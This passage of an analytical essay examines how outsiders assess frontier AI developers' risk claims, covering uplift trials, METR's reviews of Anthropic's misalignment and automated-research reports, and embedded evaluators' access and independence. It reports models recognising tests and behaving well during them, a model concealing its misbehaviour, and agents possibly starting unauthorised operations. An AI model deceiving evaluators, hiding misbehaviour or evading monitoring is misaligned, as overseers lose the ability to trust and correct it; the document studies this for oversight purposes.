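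Results on computer-based tasks were very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). That study had only 57 participants, who answered questions or wrote code instead of handling cells. Both results could easily be right, because knowing what to do is only part of laboratory work.

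### Why the trial cannot answer later warnings

The trial weakened the argument that high scores on biology tests meant the models of 2025 could already turn beginners into capable virologists. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27 per cent of the AI group would finish the core tasks, against 12 per cent of the other group. A member of the trial team, writing for METR (2026), reports that several people lowered their estimates of the current risk somewhat after seeing the results.

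But a developer that warns about a model released in 2026 is warning about a newer model than the trial tested. According to METR, companies launched four new frontier models while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, so trials like it will usually report on models that companies have already replaced. A critic who used this trial's result against a later warning would have to assume that the newer models are no more helpful than the ones tested.

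A reanalysis of the trial's own records gives good reason to doubt that. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked at a task in which participants had to choose pieces of DNA before joining them in the laboratory. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly. Only 12 finished the task, which suggested that most had failed at the bench:

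12 ÷ 56 ≈ 21%

But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, some right and some wrong. Their notebooks showed that only 29 had finally used pieces and a method that could have worked. Among these, the success rate was:

12 ÷ 29 ≈ 41%

The other 31 went wrong before their laboratory skill could matter, and the transcripts showed that the models had often given bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of these mistakes and handled poorly worded questions better. The 41 per cent may be too high for beginners in general, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Checking a newer model's advice is also not the same as running a new trial. But the models' own errors were evidently part of the barrier in 2025, and developers can correct those.

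The trial also tested only beginners, so it can't show how much AI would help a trained biologist, who would be better at spotting wrong advice. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns against relying on lack of laboratory experience as a safeguard at all.

### Marketing and the cost of being wrong

Anthropic benefited from the attention that Mythos received. A company can profit from a true warning, so this motive does not show that the warning was false, but it is a reason to look for outside evidence. AISI's tests, the public hashes and the rise in disclosed flaws make it very unlikely that Anthropic invented its claims outright. It is more reasonable to suspect Anthropic's emphasis, because the company described a single leap where Epoch AI found a clear advance in one skill and an uncertain advance in another.

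Commentators sometimes exaggerated more than the company did. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, called Mythos "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth", but later withdrew the claim. He still thought the size of the jump mattered less than what models could now do. If GPT-5.5 had been just as capable, more people would soon have had access to the same skills, which would have been worse for defenders.

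The two possible mistakes about such a warning have very different costs. Suppose that a warning has probability *p* of being true, that ignoring a true warning would cost *L*, and that acting on a false one would cost *C*. If acting would prevent the whole loss, it is worthwhile when:

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (C + L)

If the loss would be 20 times the cost of acting, the threshold is 1 ÷ 21, or about 5 per cent. A critic whose evidence lowered the probability from 50 to 20 per cent would have made an important discovery, but people should still take precautions. Biddle and Leuschner described the same imbalance between producer risk and public risk for chemicals.

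Anyone who imagines a large enough *L* can abuse the formula to justify almost any precaution. The figures need evidence too. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to consider a future trial finding that AI made success five times as likely. They associated that result with a doubled chance of a human-caused outbreak. This is a guess, but it gives critics and developers a specific result to argue about before anyone runs the trial.

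False alarms also do more harm than they first seem to. Worthless AI-written reports helped to end curl's payments to people who found flaws, and even the accurate reports of 2026 left Stenberg working such long hours that his wife became concerned. Irei (2026) was still asking in December, in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, whether the security industry had overreacted to a series of AI-discovered flaws in October. Restricting a model also keeps it from defenders whom the developer did not choose. It was not until October that Anthropic expanded its scheme for qualified security professionals to apply for access to its most capable models.

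These costs depend on which precaution people take. METR's author recommends that companies build and test safeguards before a trial proves them necessary, since a company can tighten or relax the safeguards on a model it runs on its own computers. A developer planning to let people download a model needs much stronger evidence of safety, because nobody can recall the model once thousands of people have it. Fixing software faster is also unlikely to be wasted effort. *Six Months After Mythos, Here's How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026) reports that many companies can take weeks or months to fix a disclosed flaw, and that businesses have made widespread but uneven changes since April. Those changes would have been worth making even if Mythos had been no better than GPT-5.5.

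## Reviews of developers' own safety arguments

Hacking tests and laboratory trials measure what a model can do or help people to do. Developers publish risk reports that use such results to argue that their models pose little danger. Outsiders can check these arguments without running the model, just as Nicholas Brown and his co-authors checked the mathematics of the positivity ratio without repeating the original observations of business meetings.

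The reviewer has to decide whether the risk is low and, separately, whether the report gives good reason to think so. The second judgement depends on how likely the developer would have been to get the same evidence if the risk were high. Suppose a safe model would pass a certain test with probability 0.95 and a dangerous one with probability 0.90. If the odds are even beforehand, the probability that a model that passes is safe is:

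0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%

The model may well be safe, but the test has given almost no reason to believe it.

### Critiques from public documents

In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, reviewed OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic's published reports on tests for dangerous abilities. His main complaint was that the companies gave results without explaining why they implied safety. OpenAI, for example, reported that its o3 model did well on one biology test and matched or beat human experts on three others. It said its models were close to being able to help beginners create known biological threats, but did not explain how it knew that o3 had not yet reached that point, or what result would have changed its mind. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro without human scores for comparison.

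He also thought that weak elicitation had made many models look less capable than they were. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported scores of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for Sonnet 3.7. METR had already measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6. The difference between the two organisations' scores for that model was ten times the improvement Anthropic reported from one model to the next. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but did not say why.

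On Google DeepMind's only test of AI research ability, its model's score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company allowed several attempts at each task. An increase of that size is unsurprising, because a model that succeeds in 15 per cent of independent attempts has about a 73 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in eight (1 − 0.85^8). The higher figure matters more to a user who can try several times and keep the best answer.

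Meta concluded from hacking tests that its model had no dangerous abilities. Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, and on one set of them the score rose from 5 to 100 per cent. Stein-Perlman still believed that the model was not dangerous, but Meta's low scores did not support that conclusion.

He admitted to choosing his examples selectively, because the companies published too little for a systematic survey. The examples therefore don't show how often companies' tests are this poor. A critic working from public documents can also point out a missing step in a company's argument without knowing whether the company has a good reason that it didn't publish.

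Public documents are enough to show that a claim is unclear, though. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had made its staff about four times as productive. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examined what that meant. On one reading, Anthropic would be equally happy to have no AI at all if its technical staff could do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood judged a gain of that size very unlikely. Anthropic was more careful in *When AI builds itself*, where it reported that each engineer was producing eight times as many lines of code but added that this figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

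### The May 2026 review of automated research

METR could go further than these critics because Anthropic showed it unpublished material. The arrangement began with a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which METR assessed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In May 2026 METR reviewed part of a February report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The fear is that a model able to do research by itself could produce dangerous advances faster than people could respond.

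For each major claim, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* considers whether Anthropic gave enough information and whether the reasoning was sound, and recommends ways to reduce the risk. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of employees who used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the framing was poor. In earlier research, METR had also found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

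The sample size alone can leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose a company asks 20 employees, chosen at random, whether the model could replace a researcher, and all 20 say no. The largest share of the whole staff who might say yes, at 95 per cent confidence, is:

1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 13.9%

A larger survey would lower this figure but would not help if most employees misjudged the model in the same direction. In a separate post on surveys of AI use, METR (2026) recommended defining the quantity carefully and asking managers or people who study productivity before asking individual researchers.

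Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. In the example, having 19 answers instead of 20 would raise the limit only from 13.9 to 14.6 per cent. But the missing answer might have been the only yes, and the company would then have wrongly reported a unanimous result.

METR's objection to the overall argument was more serious. Anthropic had concentrated on full automation, but a model that can't replace researchers might still make them much faster, and the danger could begin at that point. Six months later, METR found evidence that something like this was happening at Anthropic.

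METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because its own tests had indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research independently in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of those fields. The tests are the better evidence, because a company that had automated part of its research might not have disclosed it.

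METR published its original review alongside an updated version that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report. The review therefore led to corrections but did not overturn the conclusion.

### The October 2026 review of misalignment

Anthropic published its next risk report, which ran to 186 pages, in August 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of the risk of misalignment from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

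Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the case into eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Others are that severe hidden misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from several other kinds of misalignment. In a simplified form, the argument is:

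risk = P(misaligned) × P(able to do covert harm, if misaligned) × P(safeguards fail, if it tries)

If any one of these probabilities is small enough, the risk is low whatever the others are. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's best guess that the risk from the models of July 2026 was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They also suspected that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

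A hypothetical example shows why a reviewer's reason for agreeing matters. Suppose the developer puts the three probabilities at 2, 1 and 20 per cent. The reviewer accepts the 1 per cent for ability, but thinks the evidence can't rule out a 50 per cent chance of misalignment, or that the safeguards would always fail.

| | Developer's estimate of the risk | Reviewer's upper estimate |
|---|---|---|
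| Current model, 1% chance of the necessary ability | 0.004% | 0.5% |
| Later model, 50% chance of the necessary ability | 0.2% | 25% |

The two might both call the current risk low, but they would disagree completely about the later model. If their agreement depends on the current model's limited abilities, they have to check whether they still agree each time those abilities improve.

Anthropic acknowledged much of this uncertainty. It noted, among other limitations, that the models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, that abilities or tendencies may change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks. Recognising tests is a particular problem because a dangerous model that recognises a test can behave well during it. As with the pass in the earlier example, good behaviour is then almost as likely from a dangerous model as from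 a safe one.

The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. This review may have caught mistakes in the reasoning, but it isn't independent evidence about Claude's aims, because any hidden aim could have influenced the review too.

METR's review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, which Anthropic let them discuss without redactions. They could judge how well the evidence supported the argument, but they did not check the report against Anthropic's underlying records.

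### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The August report also covered automated research, where Anthropic kept its rating at "low". Benzinga (2026) reported the company's view that AI had significantly sped up its internal research but had not yet doubled its speed. Anthropic was less confident of this than before, because its models now did so well on its most concrete tests that the tests could no longer measure improvement.

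From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated the pace of research at Anthropic with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did not try the unreleased models. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, with much of the most informative evidence redacted.

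Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The published part of the evidence comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared the slopes of the trend before and after October 2025:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before

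A result of 1 would mean no change. Bot Mutiny lists the following estimates:

| Acceleration | What the figure covers |
|---|---|
| 1.9 | METR's main analysis of AECI scores |
| 1.5 to 2.8 | The 95% confidence interval for that analysis |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | The range when METR changed its analysis choices |
| 1.4 | The result with all developers' models included |
| 1.3 to 3 | Figures that would not have surprised METR, considering all its evidence |

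### Why the estimates differ

The 95 per cent interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the interval accounts for error in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include in the trend.

The range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. Suppose a company's models progress from easy tasks to medium ones in one year, and from medium to hard ones in the next. If the medium tasks are 15 points above the easy ones, and the hard tasks are another 30 points up, the rate of progress has doubled. If the hard tasks are only 18 points above the medium ones, progress is 1.2 times as fast. The models have passed the same tests in both cases. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the scores alone can't show which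 is right.

Adding other developers' models gives the index more results for estimating each benchmark's difficulty, which can also change the scores of Anthropic's models. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would have exaggerated the later rise. Or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, so the comparison understates their ability. The first explanation favours 1.4 and the second 1.9. New tasks that no developer had seen would help to decide between them.

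Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier Anthropic document put the acceleration at about 1.7, and that the latest unreleased models raised it to about 1.9. He thinks that with public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and then continued at its old rate.

METR's data are evidence against a single jump with no change in slope, but a jump might explain part of the rise and a smaller change in slope the rest. A commenter replotted METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fitted well. For example, suppose an index had been rising by 15 points a year. If the slope doubles, the index rises 30 points in the first year. It also rises 30 points if it jumps by 6 and then climbs at 24 points a year, which is 1.6 times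 the old rate. In the second year, it rises another 30 points in the first case but only 24 in the second.

Even the lowest estimate in the table is an increase, and there is good evidence that Anthropic's progress on this kind of task has sped up. The benchmarks do not show that the pace has exactly doubled. METR's judgement of "about twice" depends partly on evidence that readers can't see, so readers have less reason than METR to be confident in it.

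### How much of the increase comes from AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, as the explanation. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. If the causes multiply one another, the calculation is:

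2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

They then moved their forecasts of when AI will outperform human researchers to earlier dates. Those forecasts aren't further evidence of an acceleration, because they depend on METR's estimate and would share any errors in it.

A blogger suggested another cause for Anthropic's speedup in a comment on METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running discussion thread. OpenAI's progress had roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which developers train with large amounts of reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for successful answers). Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so perhaps Anthropic was only getting the same benefit a year later. This would explain why each company had one doubling. Nobody attributed OpenAI's doubling to help from AI, because AI agents were still too weak in 2024.

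METR's account of late 2025 allows for this. The disagreement is about why Anthropic was still progressing so quickly a year later. A new training method could keep progress fast for more than a year, as one seems to have done at OpenAI, so the continued pace does not by itself indicate AI assistance. METR had other reasons for its 80 per cent figure, but Anthropic redacted some of the evidence behind them, and the company's own staff disagreed about the share. This makes the figure one of METR's hardest for an outsider to check.

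Pretraining loss could provide a partial check. It measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, so better reinforcement learning can't improve it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in December, a month after METR's assessment. Outsiders can now look for a change of pace in a measure to which the blogger's explanation would not apply.

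In informal polls, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, far above METR's estimate. METR treated this as very loose evidence because staff had voted with emoji reactions. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why the 12-fold figure doesn't contradict a doubling of overall progress.

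Models improve through better algorithms and through more training compute. If algorithms account for a share *s* of normal progress and compute grows as before, algorithmic progress must speed up by a factor *x* to double the total:

s × x + (1 − s) = 2, so x = 1 + 1/s

*x* is 2.5 when *s* is two-thirds and 3 when *s* is one-half. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must speed up by a factor of *x*², or between 6 and 9. Cotra allows for an *x* as low as 2, which widens the range to between 4 and 9. She then raises her guess to about 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

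The answer changes a lot with the assumptions, so its closeness to 12 may be a coincidence. Still, even if Redwood Research was right to doubt a fourfold gain in April, its doubts may have been out of date by October.

### Whether the public wording was too weak

Anthropic's public report in August said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but also said that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

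METR was right about this. A reader of the public sentence could reasonably have imagined 1.3 or 1.5, and the difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either version. But the sentence may have been true, because Anthropic was comparing its pace with what it would have been without AI, while METR was comparing it with an earlier period. If AI caused only 80 per cent of a doubling, it contributed a factor of about 1.7, still below two. However, AI already gave researchers some help before October 2025, so a comparison with that period may understate its full effect.

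The distinction matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra describes it, the company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and when AI is a plausible cause. The threshold counts the whole acceleration, not just the part due to AI. Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That conclusion is too firm for an estimate whose interval starts at 1.5, especially as a slow period before late 2025 may have made Anthropic's later progress look more dramatic.

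METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, was more cautious. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic disputed little of this. That week it told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details could help competitors.

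None of METR's reviews from May, October and November overturned Anthropic's main conclusion about risk. In the first two, METR found that the company had not given enough evidence for it, and in November it suggested that the public wording had understated how much AI was speeding up research. In May and October, METR agreed with the conclusion largely because of what the models could not yet do. If Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast, that reason will stop holding sooner, and the company will need better evidence about its models' aims and its own safeguards.

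## Access, independence and the right to publish

METR could study the pace of Anthropic's research only because Anthropic let it see internal records and interview staff. Someone who tests a public model needs no such permission but sees only what customers see. An auditor who wants to see more has to ask the company, which can attach conditions such as secrecy, a right to remove passages from the report, or an end date for the access. Deeper access makes the auditor more dependent on the company, and an auditor who hopes to return next year also has a reason not to offend it.

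### Why auditors want to work inside the company

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a model's final checkpoint shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. First, developers often use a model internally long before they release it, so it could do harm before any outsider sees it. Second, much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use, which nobody can learn by testing the model. Third, a model that recognises a test may behave well during it. Apollo has a stake in this argument, because it tests models for deception and would gain work from deeper access, but METR ran into the same limits with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

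OpenAI told METR about internal incidents in which the model misbehaved and tried to conceal it. METR found this fairly reassuring, because a company that notices crude misbehaviour might also notice something worse. But if a later model appears to misbehave less, it may have improved, or it may have learned to avoid detection. METR concluded that ordinary testing before release cannot distinguish these possibilities, and that an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems to do so.

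### The terms side by side

A veto lets a company stop a report from being published, a redaction right only lets it remove information, and a right of delay only lets it postpone publication. The table compares three recent arrangements. The four assessors at OpenAI are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Four assessors at OpenAI, November 2026 |
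|---|---|---|---|
| What they see | The final model, a version without guardrails, the model's raw reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire | Internal tools and systems, with access like an employee's | Internal work within an agreed scope, on site |
| Who pays | METR takes no money from AI companies but uses free tokens | The same | The same rule for METR |
| Who controls publication | OpenAI had to approve the text | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
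| Who can end it | OpenAI controlled access to the model | No law stops Anthropic from withdrawing access | Pilots have fixed terms, such as six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo |

METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check its report on GPT-5.6 Sol only for confidential material, and METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Such a right could influence what an evaluator writes even if the company never uses it.

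METR had more freedom in an earlier exercise. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. The companies saw a draft a week before publication and could not veto it, but they could redact non-public information about themselves. They could also leave the exercise silently at any point before approving the use of that information.

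If companies can leave an evaluation without the public being told, the published record can be biased even if every report in it is accurate. Suppose ten companies take part, and three would receive unfavourable reports. If two of those three leave, readers will see one unfavourable report out of eight, or 12.5 per cent, instead of three out of ten, or 30 per cent. Four companies stayed in METR's exercise, but readers can't know whether a fifth joined and left.

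METR was unusually frank about how its need for good working relationships with companies affected its behaviour. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant". It is good practice for an evaluator to leave out claims it can't solidly defend, but METR might have tried harder to establish the same claims about a company it didn't need. The report still reached the unflattering conclusion that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small unauthorised operations.

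In October Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that the company can't veto what they publish. This was a big change for METR, which had once described its work with AI companies as informal and said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had no formal access commitments from them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but the company gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish than METR.

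OpenAI's agreements are more limited. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. For example, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Six Apollo staff will examine a wider area, including whether training rewards a model for undermining human control and whether anyone would notice the model reasoning about doing so.

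A team with six weeks will probably learn more from one well-chosen question than from a broad review of the whole company, but readers may take a favourable answer to that question as approval of everything else. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) therefore stresses Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly. If OpenAI refused to show Apollo something important, Apollo could at least tell readers.

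### The November redactions

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's November study of the pace of research at the company. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but it reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

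METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers knew that the public evidence was incomplete and roughly where the gaps were. Without this disclosure, they might have assumed that the published benchmark scores were METR's whole case for saying that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

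But knowing where the redactions are does not let readers check METR's judgement. If the hidden evidence had been a single clear number, readers would only have had to trust METR to report it honestly. They also had to trust its interpretation, because METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. If experts judging such ambiguous evidence were right 70 per cent of the time, a reader who started at even odds and trusted them completely could be at most 70 per cent confident in their conclusion. Other specialists might find a better interpretation, but only if they could see the evidence.

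Redactions can also bias the evidence that outsiders see, even unintentionally. Suppose six pieces of evidence suggest fast progress and four suggest slow progress. If the company removes five of the six because they reveal how it became faster, outsiders will see only one piece suggesting fast progress and four suggesting slow progress. METR's disclosures guard against the worst version of this problem, because METR had seen all the evidence and based its conclusion on all of it.

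METR began its study in August, two months before Anthropic announced that METR would face only narrow redactions. The November redactions therefore don't show how Anthropic will use its power to redact under the new terms. The next full assessment will be a better test of how narrow the redactions are in practice.

### The dispute over METR's independence

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no. The essay responded to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks.

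Gyges first objects that METR is too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant generally could not audit a company run by former housemates or partners. Gyges thinks such a rule would probably require METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

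The second objection concerns money. METR is funded by donations and has never accepted funding from an AI company. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. But it uses large quantities of free tokens, which the companies normally sell and which Gyges estimates are worth millions of dollars. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a programme at the RAND Corporation. That programme was funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to end up at METR, but admits to having no proof.

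The essay also objects that METR is much smaller and less powerful than Anthropic. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. If METR becomes inconvenient, Anthropic can ask it to leave, which a bank cannot do to a government examiner.

The last objection is the strongest, and it would apply even to an evaluator with no friends at Anthropic. METR can publish a warning, but it can't order the company to stop, demand a document or fine anyone. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors reasonably describes where the evaluators sit, but it is misleading about their authority.

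The objection that METR is too small is weaker. Its website lists 25 technical staff, more than Gyges implies, and the equivalent of two and a half of them carried out the November study. A small team can check a specific claim but can't watch everything that happens in a large AI company, so its silence on a subject shouldn't reassure readers.

According to Bot Mutiny, METR used its free tokens in the November study mostly to analyse data. The tokens save METR money it would otherwise spend on that work, but several companies supply them, so no single company could end METR's work by cutting them off. The social ties are a more serious concern, because even scrupulously honest people can find a friend's explanation more plausible than a stranger's. METR's published judgements give some reassurance, since it called Anthropic's case against misalignment far from adequate and criticised the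 wording of the company's August report. But METR also agreed in each of its 2026 reviews that the current risk was low, and its critics will notice that this conclusion mattered more to the company than the criticism did.

Gyges suggests that an accounting firm publicly review METR's conflicts of interest. That would be more useful than arguing about motives from outside. METR already publishes a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose in its reports any conflicts it can't remove, so the firm could check whether METR keeps to these commitments.

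Evaluators can also become financially dependent on the company they assess. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. As Stanciuc points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic will pay Accenture while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, it would come to $200 million a year, well under 1 per cent of Accenture's revenue. But it could be most of the evaluation team's income, and the people on that team would lose their jobs if Anthropic left. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it would not welcome a finding that made those clients nervous.

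### Publishing evidence instead of verdicts

An independent auditor still needs specific claims to check. Cotra (2026), writing for herself rather than for METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Researchers have not settled on a way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Companies report scores on tests for misalignment, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests.

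She wants outside investigators to behave more like scientists than accountants. They would form hypotheses about the risk, look for many kinds of evidence and publish as much of it as they could. Readers would still have to trust the investigators not to lie, but would no longer have to rely on their judgement on difficult questions.

Cotra expects three benefits. Companies could copy one another's safety methods, which they rarely describe in enough detail now. Scientists outside the industry, who would suffer from a catastrophe but have less to gain from speed, could join the argument about standards. And everyone could see which evaluators were competent, so a company would find it harder to hire a friendly one. The last benefit answers part of Gyges's criticism, because an evaluator's friendships matter less when outsiders can check the work.

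Cotra's example was METR's investigation of a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR published an appendix on its methods but not its code or prompts. She thought a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could. Six weeks later, the November study fell far short of that standard.

The redactions also show a problem with her first benefit. She wants companies to publish details that competitors can use, but Anthropic removed details for that very reason. A company could publish a method for monitoring agents while keeping secret a method for training them faster. But evidence about the pace of research may reveal both how great the danger is and how the company got ahead. Delaying publication could help, since a training method loses commercial value as competitors catch up, but it would be less useful for a warning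 about the next few months.

Cotra is right about a claim such as "the risk is low", which no audit can confirm the way an accountant confirms a bank balance. But she goes too far if she means that verification should wait. An embedded evaluator can now check a company's promise that its monitoring covers every internal agent, or that it tests each model before employees use it. A broken promise would also be good evidence about the larger risk.

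### Four levels of assurance

Evaluators also need a way to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). An auditor who reaches a higher level has taken less on trust:

- At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI.
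- At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and can say more about risks across the company. They recommend this as the next goal for the most advanced developers.
- At AAL-3, the auditor takes fewer assumptions for granted and assesses the full range of the company's systems, procedures and risks.
- At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out deception by the company on any matter important enough to affect the conclusions.

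AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. The hardest part of ruling out deception is showing that nothing is missing. A financial auditor can ask a bank to confirm a company's balance instead of relying on the company's own records. An AI auditor who wants to know whether a company has trained a secret model has no comparable third party to ask. Records of computing power might help, but the company usually controls those too.

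METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol looks like AAL-1, because it covered one model and relied partly on OpenAI's answers. METR's access at Anthropic is closer to AAL-2. Even with this access, METR might not have known to ask for an important set of results if somebody had kept it out of the company's systems.

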